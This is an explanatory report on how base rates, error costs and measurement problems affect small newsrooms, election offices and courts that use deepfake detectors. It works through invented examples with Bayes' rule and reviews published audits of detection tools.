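# Base rates and error costs when low-resource institutions use deepfake detectors

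## What a detector reports and how it can be wrong

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has generated or materially altered with AI so that it misrepresents what happened or who took part. A deepfake detector is a program that examines a media file and returns a score or verdict on whether AI generated or altered it. More than a dozen detectors are available online. Banks and insurance companies use them to fight fraud, and amateur investigators use them to check content circulating on social media, according to Thompson's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), a New York Times investigation.

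Small newsrooms, fact-checking groups, election offices, courts and local lenders also have reason to want deepfake detectors. They handle recordings that can lead to someone losing a job or a lawsuit, and few employ anyone who can examine a file forensically. Whether a detector helps them depends partly on the software, but also on what share of the files they check are fake, the consequences of a mistake, how many doubtful files the staff can look into, and how people behave once they know a detector is in use.

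### From file to verdict

Most detectors are neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples. Developers collect many authentic and AI-made files, label each one, and adjust the network until its output is high for the AI-made files and low for the authentic ones. The network becomes sensitive to statistical traces left by generators. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Image generators often enlarge a small internal picture to full size, which leaves regular patterns in the fine detail. Some detectors run an image through a generative model and measure how closely the model reproduces it, which tends to differ between synthetic and camera images. Early video detectors tracked blinking, head motion or the seam around a swapped face, while later ones measure implausible changes between frames or compare the action with the sound.

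When a user submits a file, the software combines measurements of this kind into a single score, usually a percentage, and compares it with a threshold. A score above the threshold produces a flag ("probably AI"), and a score below it produces a clear result ("no sign of AI found"). Someone has to choose the threshold, and raising it flags fewer authentic files but lets more fakes pass. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) uses a threshold of 50% in its audit of five image detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. A tool or a human examiner may also return an inconclusive result, explicitly declining to call the item fake or authentic.

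A score of 90% means a 90% chance that the file is fake only if the developer has calibrated the tool, that is, checked that about nine in ten files with that score are fake, and only for a mix of files like the one in the check. Users can seldom repeat this check because, as *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a study of detectors on political deepfakes, points out, people who turn to a detector usually lack reliable knowledge of which files are genuine. The score also doesn't show where a file was altered. *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives the example of a photograph that a tool rates "70 percent human". From that rating, a reporter learns very little about which elements someone altered, and even less about whether the picture is true.

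Some AI companies embed an invisible signal, called a watermark, in the images their generators produce, and a matching detector checks files for it. A file without the watermark may still be synthetic, because another company's generator may have made it. A positive result can also be doubtful. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's SynthID detector labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

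### What a verdict leaves open

A flag describes the file, but most of what an institution wants to know is not in it. Jia and colleagues' review describes a video that reaches a newsroom after passing through several accounts and platforms. A camera captured part of the scene, a generator made another part, and someone replaced the soundtrack. The editor cannot learn from the label "AI" which parts changed, who changed them, or whether the people shown agreed to it. The reviewers judge that detection can justify a closer look but cannot by itself establish source, authorship, permission or factual truth.

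So the event in a flagged video may well have happened. Someone may have used AI to sharpen genuine footage or to read a true statement aloud. People sometimes take traces of AI as evidence of an intention to deceive, as anlen and Wojciak found in *TRIED* (2026), a paper from the civil-society group WITNESS that draws on its work with fact-checkers around the world. Conversely, a clear result does not prove that a video is real or that its caption is true. Real footage of one riot can circulate under a caption that names another, and a detector that clears it has worked correctly. A detector may also clear a synthetic file simply because the generator is newer than the detector's training examples.

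A detector can flag a file because AI altered it, even when the file misrepresents nothing. In the NewsGuard audit, Blachez and colleagues used AI tools to improve the lighting and blur unneeded background in 15 authentic photographs connected with the US-Iran war. One detector, ScamAI, flagged 93% of the retouched pictures; two others flagged 27%. Under the definition above, a photograph with better lighting that still shows what happened is not a deepfake, so an editor deciding whether to trust it would count the flag as an error. ScamAI might not, because its co-founder told the auditors that its model classifies a real image with an AI filter on it as manipulated. Published error rates therefore depend on what the tester meant by "fake", and an institution has to settle its own definition before it counts errors.

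### The four outcomes and who pays for them

Once that meaning is settled, every file is either a deepfake or authentic, and the detector either flags it or clears it. A deepfake that the detector flags is a true positive, and one that it clears is a miss. An authentic file that the detector flags is a false positive, and one that it clears is a correct clear result. The true-positive rate is the share of deepfakes that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of authentic files that it flags.

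A tool can rarely raise false alarms yet miss many fakes, or the reverse. In the NewsGuard audit, Sightengine flagged none of the 15 authentic photographs but caught only five of the 15 whose meaning AI edits had changed. AI or Not caught all 15 and wrongly flagged one authentic photograph. These samples are tiny, and error rates vary with the material. Hive also flagged none of the authentic photographs, but in *Fit for Purpose?* it wrongly flagged 65.96% of the real videos. Across more than a dozen tools and over 1,000 scans, Thompson found that detectors were generally better at identifying real images than fake ones, and that most missed AI alterations to real photographs. A buyer therefore cannot assume which kind of error a tool will make more often.

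The institution that runs a detector seldom suffers the worst effects of its errors. In January 2024 a recording appeared to capture the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, making racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal denied it, but the clip spread, reporters came to the suburb and death threats followed. A disgruntled employee had cloned the principal's voice, as CJR recounts. A newsroom whose detector missed such a clip would report it with more confidence, adding to the harm to the person impersonated. A false positive harms the photographer whose genuine picture an editor rejects, and the public, which doesn't get to see it. When the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to counter rumours of his death, social media users circulated a Hive result of 96.9% as proof that he was dead. The video was authentic, though a filter or light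 edit had apparently blurred its background.

When a court uses a detector, the detector's errors harm the parties, who did not choose the software. Suppose a tenant submits a genuine voicemail in which her landlord threatens her. If the detector flags it as fake and the judge disregards it, the tenant loses her evidence. If the tenant had fabricated the voicemail and the detector had cleared it, the landlord would be held responsible for a threat he never made.

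For an election office, both missed deepfakes and false positives can mislead voters. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled. If an office missed a video like that, her supporters could stay home. A false positive might label an authentic recording of a candidate making offensive remarks as fake. If the office then asked a platform to remove it, voters would lose true information and the person who posted it would be accused of forgery. The candidate would benefit from the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing an authentic recording as a deepfake.

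Even correct verdicts can cause problems. A true positive can harm someone who forwarded the file in good faith if staff treat the flag as proof of bad faith. A true negative may not settle a dispute over the file. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, experts working with WITNESS confirmed that it was authentic but had trouble documenting why, because proving that nobody manipulated a file is harder than pointing to a manipulation.

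### Screening and case examination

Institutions use detectors in two ways that call for different standards. In screening, a detector checks every incoming item, and its results decide which items a person looks at. The UK's Electoral Commission piloted this before the May 2026 elections, using a system that monitored online content for audio and video that falsely depicted candidates or misled voters about the electoral process. The Commission promised that a human analyst would review every potential deepfake before it took any action. Its chief executive later said the system had monitored about three million posts and flagged 147. Reviewers found ten of these "really quite misleading" and referred them to platforms or the police, as Ball (2026) reported in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. Some of the other 137 may have been AI-made but harmless,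 so 137 is not a count of false positives. The figures also leave out any deepfakes the system missed.

Case examination tests one item whose authenticity is already in dispute. The Pikesville recording became such a case, and the police called on two forensics experts and FBI consultants. The detector's result is then one piece of evidence alongside who denies the item, who gains from it, and how it compares with other recordings, if there are any. Sometimes the result is nearly the only evidence. A reverse image search can't help with a fabricated phone call, and anlen and Wojciak describe fact-checkers who then have little else to go on. In a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi, summarised by CJR, journalists sometimes relied too much on detectors, especially when the output matched their first instinct or their other checks had led nowhere.

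A score strong enough to move a file up the queue may be far too weak to support a public accusation. The files also differ, because an item that reaches case examination has already aroused suspicion. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity fact-checks. In the election pilot, reviewers judged ten posts in three million to be seriously misleading. The base rate is the share of deepfakes among the items an institution submits to its detector, and it can vary widely between uses of the same tool in the same week.

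### What makes an institution low-resource

A low-resource institution must act on disputed media with few staff, little money and no forensic specialist, often in a language or file type that detectors were not built for. Some tools charge per check or by subscription, and researchers told WITNESS that cheap ones tend to become expensive once they have many users. Paying does not guarantee reliable results. Staff time matters as much as money, because a person must check each flag. Some tools also require skills that staff lack. For example, one fact-checker could not use a voice tool because it required knowledge of the programming language Python.

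Language and file quality affect a detector's verdict. Many detectors are trained on English and Spanish material or on clips of a single person talking to the camera, and experts whom WITNESS consulted struggled with a Sudanese recording because their tool could not process the local language. Files that reach a small office have usually passed through messaging apps and social platforms, which compress them and remove detail that the detector needs. In 2024, the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* showed that a detector labelled a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama "not a deepfake" after testers lowered the clip's resolution and trimmed its end.

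Without a specialist, these errors go uncorrected. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting answers, including one that identified the original as manipulated. WITNESS's experts used better tools and reached a conclusive result. In a Ghanaian case, human analysts recognised their own detector's flag on an audio recording as a false positive, but an office with a free online tool and no specialist to consult would have had only the flag to go on.

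### A worked case

In this invented example, an election complaints office receives 1,000 recordings a month, and 20 of them are deepfakes, a base rate of 2%. The office screens every recording with a detector that has a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate on the office's own material. In an average month the results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
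| Deepfakes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Authentic recordings | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The staff see only the totals in this table, 67 flagged recordings and 933 clear ones, and they do not know which 18 of the 67 are fakes. The other 49 flagged recordings, nearly three in four, are authentic.

The vendor could still fairly advertise the tool as about 95% accurate, because it gives the right verdict on 949 of 1,000 files (18 deepfakes and 931 authentic recordings). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and here nearly all the correct verdicts are on authentic recordings. A program that cleared every file without examining it would be 98% accurate in this office and would catch no deepfakes. Accuracy can also mislead when most files are fake. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test set in which 79% of the images are fake, several models cleared almost none of the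 authentic pictures and still scored well on accuracy.

Two further measures help interpret a flag. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the item is fake divided by its probability if the item is authentic. For a flag in this office, it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are deepfakes, and it depends on the base rate through Bayes' rule. Here it is 18 of 67 flagged items, or about 27%.

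## How common fakes are among the items checked, and what a flag then means

In the worked case, one recording in fifty is a deepfake, and 27% of the detector's flags are correct. In an office where one in five is a deepfake, about 82% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A vendor cannot know in advance what share of an office's recordings will be deepfakes.

### From base rate to predictive value

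Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, and for a detector it amounts to counting flags. Suppose an office submits N files and a share b of them are deepfakes. The detector flags a share t of the deepfakes (its true-positive rate) and a share f of the authentic files (its false-positive rate). That makes N × b × t correct flags and N × (1 − b) × f wrong ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the positive predictive value, and N cancels because it appears in every term:

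positive predictive value = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

With the complaints office's figures this is 0.018 / 0.067, the same 27%.

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that a file is fake with the chance that it is authentic. A base rate of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives:

odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × t / f

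The term b / (1 − b) is the prior odds, the odds that an item is fake before anyone runs the detector, and t / f is the likelihood ratio, here 18. Multiplying the two turns odds of 1 to 49 into 18 to 49, which is a probability of 18 out of 67, again 27%. An office learns the prior odds by studying its own files and the likelihood ratio by testing the tool.

The detector clears 10% of deepfakes and 95% of authentic files, so a clear result has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 95, or about 0.105. It therefore cuts the odds that a file is fake to roughly a tenth of what they were. The table applies both ratios at five base rates.

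| Base rate | Odds before the result (fake to authentic) | Odds after a flag | Flagged files that are deepfakes | Cleared files that are deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 18 to 999 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 18 to 99 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 18 to 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18 to 9 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 9.5% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector flags about 51 of every 1,000 files, and on average one of those is a deepfake. The files it does not flag are almost always authentic, but mostly because 999 in 1,000 files were authentic to begin with.

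When half the files checked are fake, the danger is in the files the detector clears. It clears 525 of every 1,000 files, and 50 of those are deepfakes, so an editor who publishes everything it clears will publish a fake about one time in ten. This assumes the detector catches 90% of the fakes. If a newer generator made them and the detector caught only 30%, about 42% of the cleared files would be fake, not much lower than the 50% among all the files checked.

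With this detector, a flag is more likely right than wrong when the base rate is above about 5% (prior odds better than 1 to 18). Below that point, catching more fakes helps very little. At a 2% base rate, catching every deepfake would raise the predictive value only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%, because nearly all the files are authentic and even a small error rate on them produces many wrong flags.

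A false-positive rate of 1% may still be too high when fakes are rare. Jia and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1% of the items checked are synthetic, only about 48% of its flags are correct.

With a weaker detector, almost every flag can be false. *SoK*, a 2024 review of deepfake datasets by Layton, Tucker and colleagues, works through the case of a call centre that takes 4,400 calls a month, about four of them deepfakes. They retrained the speech detector with the best published score they knew of and measured a true-positive rate of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of 26.9%. At those rates the call centre would get about 1,186 flags a month, four of them correct. The base rate of one call in 1,074 comes from benchmarks of call-centre fraud, and applying it to cloned voices is an assumption, since nobody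 had counted those.

Tests rarely expose this problem because test sets contain a far higher share of fakes than most offices will ever receive. Layton and colleagues put the share of fakes in speech datasets at 88%, and the standard test set for their call-centre detector was about 97% fake. On a set like that, 99.8% of flags from the detector in the worked example would be correct. A vendor could truthfully publish that figure, but the complaints office could not use it to judge how many of its own flags would be correct.

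### Feeds, tip lines and disputed clips

The share of deepfakes among the files an institution checks depends on how those files reach it, so no single figure applies to every institution.

The base rate is lowest when someone monitors a whole social media feed. In the Electoral Commission's pilot, about one post in 300,000 was seriously misleading. On the same three million posts, the detector in the worked example would catch nine of the ten misleading ones and wrongly flag about 150,000 others. Even if the feed had a hundred times as many fakes, fewer than one flag in 160 would be correct.

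A tip line, where the public forwards items they doubt, should have a higher base rate because the senders have already done some sorting. It is hard to guess how much higher, because people also forward old footage, invented quotations and true pictures with false captions. Full Fact warns in its 2026 annual report that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to The Independent's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* (2026). Most items on a tip line could therefore be misleading while only a few are deepfakes, so staff who know from experience that "most of what people send us is false" should not use that impression as the base rate.

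In a queue of disputed clips, where a named person has denied saying what a recording contains, half the items might be fake. The base rate falls as more people falsely deny authentic recordings, because those recordings join the queue too. When a court or newsroom has one disputed clip, the prior odds should also reflect facts about it that a general rate leaves out, such as who supplied it and whether the original device still exists.

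An office can overestimate the probability that a clip is fake by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an editor judges that a clip is probably fake because the speaker's mouth looks smeared, then runs a detector that reacts to the same smearing. If the detector flags the clip, multiplying the editor's odds by the full likelihood ratio of 18 would count the smearing again.

### What counts as a fake

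The base rate also depends on the definition of a positive. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 and examined a random subsample of 500 by hand. They judged that 177 (35%) contained generated or manipulated images or video. Only 75 (15%) were deepfakes under the European Commission's criteria, which require material that resembles real or plausible people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Many of the other generated or manipulated posts were illustrations, infographics or obvious fantasy.

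A detector that separated those 177 posts from the rest without a mistake would still have a predictive value of only 42% for an office looking for deepfakes, because 102 of the 177 flags would point to posts that deceive nobody. The office would also measure a false-positive rate of 24%, even though the tool had made no errors under the wider definition of AI involvement. Widening the definition raises the base rate and also changes which flags are errors, so an office cannot combine a base rate under one definition with error rates under another.

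The Commission's criteria also differ from the definition used here. They would cover realistic footage of an invented person walking down an invented street, even if it misrepresents no actual event. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged posts by what they showed and used sound only as supporting evidence, so their count could miss a genuine video with a cloned voice laid over it.

### Published counts of fakes

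Two kinds of evidence on prevalence appear regularly, samples from platforms and tallies by fact-checkers. Each depends heavily on how someone chose the items.

In the sample by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 400 of the 500 posts came from searches for words connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and 11% of these were deepfakes. The other 100 came from searches for words such as "genai" and "deepfake", and 32% of those were deepfakes. The change in search terms nearly tripled the base rate, which would raise the share of correct flags from 68% to 89% with the worked detector. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that none of these figures is a platform-wide rate, since they collected posts by keyword from what the platforms recommended.

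The share also varies by platform. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) sampled top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025 and found AI-generated imagery in about 25% of results on TikTok and 4.9% on Instagram. More than 80% of that imagery looked photorealistic. The 25% and 4.9% figures count all AI imagery, deceptive or harmless, and cover only the top of a results page, where popular material collects.

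Counting the platforms' own AI labels instead would be easier, but it can miss most deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a platform label on only 14 of the 43 deepfakes that turned up in their risk-related searches.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact reports in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) that it suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it has not tried to measure this rigorously. These are counts rather than rates. Full Fact published over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 62 a month, so 27 would be over 40% of an average month's output. October may have been busier than most months, so the charity's later figure, that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what it checks, may be a better guide to a normal month.

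The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates a network of fact-checking organisations, collects monthly totals by questionnaire. For the same October, EDMO (2025) counted 210 articles about AI-generated disinformation out of 1,722 (12%), a record at the time. It counted 211 out of 1,253 (17%) for February 2026 (EDMO, 2026) and 210 out of 1,361 (15%) for June (EDMO, *FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026).

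The number of articles about AI fakes in those three months was 210, 211 and 210. The percentage rose and fell because fact-checkers published fewer or more articles about everything else. The number of contributing organisations also changes, from 38 for the December 2025 totals in EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) to 32 for the June totals. EDMO thinks June's rise from the month before probably came from a trend for AI-made videos of football fans, often sexualised, during the World Cup. An election office would be wrong to adjust its base rate because of that rise.

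EDMO's figures put the AI share in May 2026 at about 11%. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which draws on fact checks from around the world, put it at 25% (94 of 379 claims). ImageWhisperer's total had fallen from 867 claims in April and its AI-related claims had fallen by 68%, which implies an April AI share of about 34%. The drop from 34% to 25% does not show that deepfakes became rarer in May.

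All these counts cover claims that fact-checkers chose to write about. Fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading and that they can resolve, and they may skip a doubtful recording because they can't prove anything about it. A small newsroom that chooses its stories in a similar way can reasonably start by assuming that perhaps 10% to 25% of the items it checks are fake. The counts are much less useful to a lender who checks recorded phone calls.

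Incident databases, which collect reported cases of harm from AI, are even less useful for estimating how common fakes are. They include a fake only if someone recognised and reported it, usually in the press and often in English, so they miss any fake that fooled everybody. They also don't record how many authentic files people examined in the same period, so a thousand recorded deepfakes could be one in a hundred of the suspicious files in circulation or one in a million. A rising yearly total could mean more fakes or more reporters covering them. An office can still learn from the entries what kinds of fakes people make and whom they impersonate, which helps it choose examples for testing a detector.

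### How an office can estimate its own rate

The most dependable way to estimate how common fakes are is to take a random sample of everything the office submits to the detector and find out which files are fake without using the detector. Staff can call the person who made the recording, look for the original upload, or compare the clip with other recordings of the same event. The sample has to include cleared files as well as flagged ones, or it will leave out the fakes the detector missed.

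A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the base rate. If the complaints office audits 200 of its 1,000 monthly recordings, it can expect to find about four deepfakes. That is a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 5%. Across that range, the share of the detector's flags that are correct goes from about 9% to 49%. If the audit finds no fakes, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so finding none in 300 files means the base rate is probably below 1%. An office can narrow the interval by pooling several months of audits, provided the sources of its files stay much the same.

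An institution can also save effort by estimating the base rate partly from the flags it already has to investigate. Suppose a detector flags 67 of 1,000 recordings in a month, and staff confirm that 18 of the 67 are deepfakes. If they also examine a random 300 of the 933 cleared recordings and find no deepfakes, misses probably make up no more than 1% of the cleared recordings, or about nine. The month's base rate is therefore probably between 1.8% and about 2.7%. Of the 367 checks this takes, only the 300 on cleared recordings are extra work.

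Some files will remain impossible to classify, so the rate is best calculated twice, first counting all of them as authentic and then counting all of them as fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not classify 14 of their 500 posts, so the share of generated or manipulated posts in their sample is between 35% and 38%. Human checkers also miss things. Five posts that the researchers had marked as unclear or free of signs of AI turned out to carry a platform's AI label, and they treat their total as a lower bound. An audit by two busy people in an election office will probably undercount the most convincing fakes too.

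The detector's own output offers a cheaper estimate. The share of files that it flags, p, consists of the flagged deepfakes and the wrongly flagged authentic files, so p = b × t + (1 − b) × f. Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

base rate = (p − f) / (t − f)

The complaints office can estimate what share of its recordings are fake without examining any of them. Its detector flags 67 of 1,000 recordings, or 6.7%. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 1.7%, and dividing that by 85% (the 90% detection rate minus the 5% false-positive rate) gives 2%, which is the true share.

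The formula gives the wrong base rate if the false-positive rate put into it is wrong. Suppose the office uses the vendor's figure of 5%, but the real rate on its own compressed phone recordings is 7%. In a month with no deepfakes, the detector would flag about 70 of the 1,000 recordings, and the formula would return a base rate of 2.4%. In a month with 20 deepfakes, it would flag about 87, and the formula would return 4.3%, more than twice the true rate of 2%. If the office learned the real false-positive rate and put 7% into the formula with its 6.7% flag rate, the answer would be slightly below zero. A negative result means that the detector flagged no more recordings than false alarms alone would produce.

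At low base rates, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a small mistake about how many false alarms to expect can exceed the number of fakes the office is trying to estimate. At a base rate of 50%, the same mistake barely matters, and the formula would give 51%. Even if the office knew the error rates exactly, chance variation would make 67 flags in one month compatible with a base rate from about 0.2% to 3.8%. A full year at the same volume would narrow that range to about 1.5% to 2.5%. The formula is therefore worth using only with error rates the office has measured on its own material, and it works better for tracking changes over a long period than for judging a single month.

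An office that cannot do any of this can still follow the advice of Layton and colleagues to calculate with several base rates, including one ten times higher and one ten times lower than its best guess. If the guess is 2%, the worked detector's flags would be correct about 4% of the time at a base rate of 0.2%, 27% at 2% and 82% at 20%. The staff need a better estimate only if they would respond to a flag differently across these cases, for example by publishing an accusation at 82% and ignoring the flag at 4%.

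### Combining several detectors

When one tool's flag is right only 27% of the time, running the recording through a second detector can help a lot, provided the two detectors' errors are independent. After one flag, the odds that the recording is fake are 18 to 49. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags it, the office multiplies the odds by 18 again, which gives 324 to 49, or a probability of 87%. If the second detector clears the recording, the office multiplies by 0.105 instead, and the probability drops to about 4%.

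The multiplication is valid only if the two tools make their mistakes independently. The complaints office's detector wrongly flags 49 authentic recordings each month, and an independent second tool would wrongly flag 5% of those, or two or three. But whatever set off the first detector, perhaps heavy compression or background noise, may well set off the second. Suppose the second tool wrongly flags 20 of the 49 and catches 17 of the 18 deepfakes. Then 17 of the 37 recordings with two flags are fake, or 46%. If the tools always err on the same files, the second flag adds no information and the figure stays at 27%.

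Vendors rarely publish enough for an office to judge whether two detectors make mistakes independently. Two products may have learned from the same public datasets or even contain the same model. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) left commercial services out of *Fusion Under Component Failure* because the vendors don't disclose their models and training data. Among the open models they tested, two versions of one model disagreed on 14% of images, compared with 34% for the average pair. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove independence, though. In the NewsGuard audit, at least one of the five detectors differed from the rest on 35 of 45 images, but several of them could still have been wrong about the same authentic photographs. To check its own tools for shared errors, an office has to run them on files it knows are authentic and count how often they wrongly flag the same one.

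The predictive value of a flag also depends on how an office combines the verdicts of several detectors. Suppose it runs two detectors that have the error rates in the worked example and make errors independently. If it treats a file as suspect when either detector flags it, it will catch 99% of the deepfakes but wrongly flag nearly 10% of the authentic files, and the predictive value falls from 27% to 17%. If it requires both flags, the predictive value rises to 87%, but it misses 19% of the deepfakes.

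Software can also learn how much weight to give each of several detectors. Singh and colleagues built such a system, called an ensemble, from three openly available detectors that together produce five scores. They tested it on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them photographs and half made by StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019. The ensemble and its best single component were each right on 94.7% of the pictures, but the ensemble wrongly flagged 6.6% of the photographs and the component only 0.7%. Although their accuracy was the same on this half-fake test set, if only 1% of the images were fake, the ensemble's predictive value would be 0.13 and the component's 0.57.

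The ensemble did catch more fakes, with a true-positive rate of 96% against the component's 90%. The component had the advantage of being trained on pictures from a similar generator. The photographs and synthetic faces in the test also had different compression settings, so the detectors may have told them apart partly by compression. When Singh and colleagues tried the tools on 80 screenshots from another collection, none did measurably better than chance. The result is good evidence that combining detectors can lower the predictive value, but it is of little help in choosing a detector.

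Some failures occurred because three of the five scores came from versions of one model that prepared images in the same way, so an image that broke the preparation step removed all three scores. For a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth strongly indicated a real picture, yet the ensemble returned a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. Singh and colleagues suggest that a system should give no verdict unless at least two differently designed detectors have produced a score.

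In one study, combining components was worthwhile only after the weighting had been refitted on images of the kind to be judged. The refitted ensemble was right on 98% of the faces, well above the single component. Its predictive value was also 98% on the test set, where half the images were fake. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49, and so to a predictive value of about 33% where 1% of images are fake, which is much better than the earlier 13% but still below the single component's 57%. Each refit used 1,600 images already correctly labelled as real or synthetic, and few small newsrooms or election offices have anything like that many.

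## Measuring a detector's error rates on the institution's own material

The worked case assumed that the detector's 90% true-positive rate and 5% false-positive rate hold for the complaints office's own material. No vendor can supply these rates for the office's material, because a vendor tests its product on the files it has, which come from the generators it knows about, at a threshold suited to those files. But the office can measure its own false-positive rate with a modest test, and that rate is the more important of the two when fakes are rare.

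### Why a published figure does not transfer

One reason to test a detector on the institution's own material is that generators change. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested six open-source detectors on more than 500,000 images whose faces they had swapped with two popular programs. The detectors had scored almost perfectly on older test sets, in which many of the fakes come from generators that predate 2019. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic file. Fewer than half of the detectors got above 60%, and the worst scored 50%, the same as guessing. Both researchers work for Sumsub, an identity-verification company that may gain if free detectors look weak, but they published their code and images, so others can check the result.

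Compression can reduce a detector's performance as much as a new generator can. In *LADDER*, Chen and Xu (2026) retrained Xception, an image-recognition network common in deepfake research, to detect lip-synced video, in which software alters a speaker's mouth to match new audio. Its AUC was 93% on lightly compressed clips, 67% on heavily compressed copies and 58% after strong blurring. In *Fit for Purpose?*, by contrast, extra compression and blurring changed most detectors' AUC by less than a tenth, probably because the clips came from social media and had already lost their fine detail. A test on clean originals would miss the drop that compression can cause.

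A detector's error rates can differ between languages for reasons that have little to do with speech. In a seven-language video collection that Chen and Xu used, the share of French clips running at 30 frames per second was 36 percentage points higher among authentic clips than among fakes. In Russian, it was 77 points higher among fakes. A detector that had learned to treat a high frame rate as a sign of authenticity would do well on the French clips and fail on the Russian ones.

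Cases from WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts, illustrate these mismatches. anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, describes a leaked audio clip from Cambodia that appeared to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer, and background noise and heavy compression made analysis harder. In Ghana, a suspected deepfake video of a political figure produced an uncertain result, which anlen attributes partly to compression and partly to the subject's darker skin tone. In Sudan, a leaked walkie-talkie transmission appeared to record military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. The tools' training data contained no walkie-talkie audio, and the analysts reported only low confidence.

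The Force receives hard cases, so these three can't show how often tools fail. They do suggest checking how a detector responds to files it cannot handle before relying on it. Some detectors reject such files, while others return a confident percentage even for an unfamiliar type of audio, which is a much bigger problem for an office.

### Six free tools and two investigators

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools*, tested six free browser-based tools of the kind a small newsroom could use. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience worked through 250 images. Three of the tools (Forensically, FotoForensics, and InVID & WeVerify) highlight uneven compression, noise or duplicated regions, and the user interprets the patterns. The investigators tried these on 100 images, 63 of them fake. The other three are AI classifiers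 that return "real" or "fake" with a percentage, and they judged a separate 150 images, 90 of them fake.

The table converts the published rates into counts and adds the likelihood ratio of a flag.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| InVID & WeVerify | 55 of 63 (87%) | 23 of 37 (62%) | 1.4 |
| FotoForensics | 53 of 63 (84%) | 16 of 37 (43%) | 1.9 |
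| Forensically | 52 of 63 (83%) | 11 of 37 (30%) | 2.8 |
| FaceOnLive | 63 of 90 (70%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 8.4 |
| Bitmind | 47 of 90 (52%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 6.3 |
| DecopyAI | 43 of 90 (48%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 7.2 |

A flag reached through InVID & WeVerify carries almost no information. In the complaints office, where 2% of files are fake, it would raise the probability that a file is fake to only 2.8%. The analysis platforms react to ordinary resizing and recompression, and Rettinger and colleagues describe a genuine photograph that aroused suspicion because it showed a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background. Some of the authentic images in this set were edited photographs, so part of the false-positive rate reflects harmless editing. The investigators made the final call, so the rate depends on them as much as on the software, and less experienced staff might do worse.

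The classifiers rarely flagged authentic images, but those images came from public collections such as CelebA and FFHQ. Developers often train on these collections, and a classifier trained on them would make fewer mistakes on such pictures than on a blurry photograph from a reader's phone. The test also used only 60 authentic images, so the true rate behind the 8% figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%.

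The classifiers' detection rates depended heavily on the generator. DecopyAI caught all ten images from StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2. None of the three classifiers caught any of the ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service for making talking avatars. An overall detection rate of 70% or 48% is therefore an average over a mix of generators that the researchers chose, and an office that receives mostly HeyGen fakes would get a very different rate.

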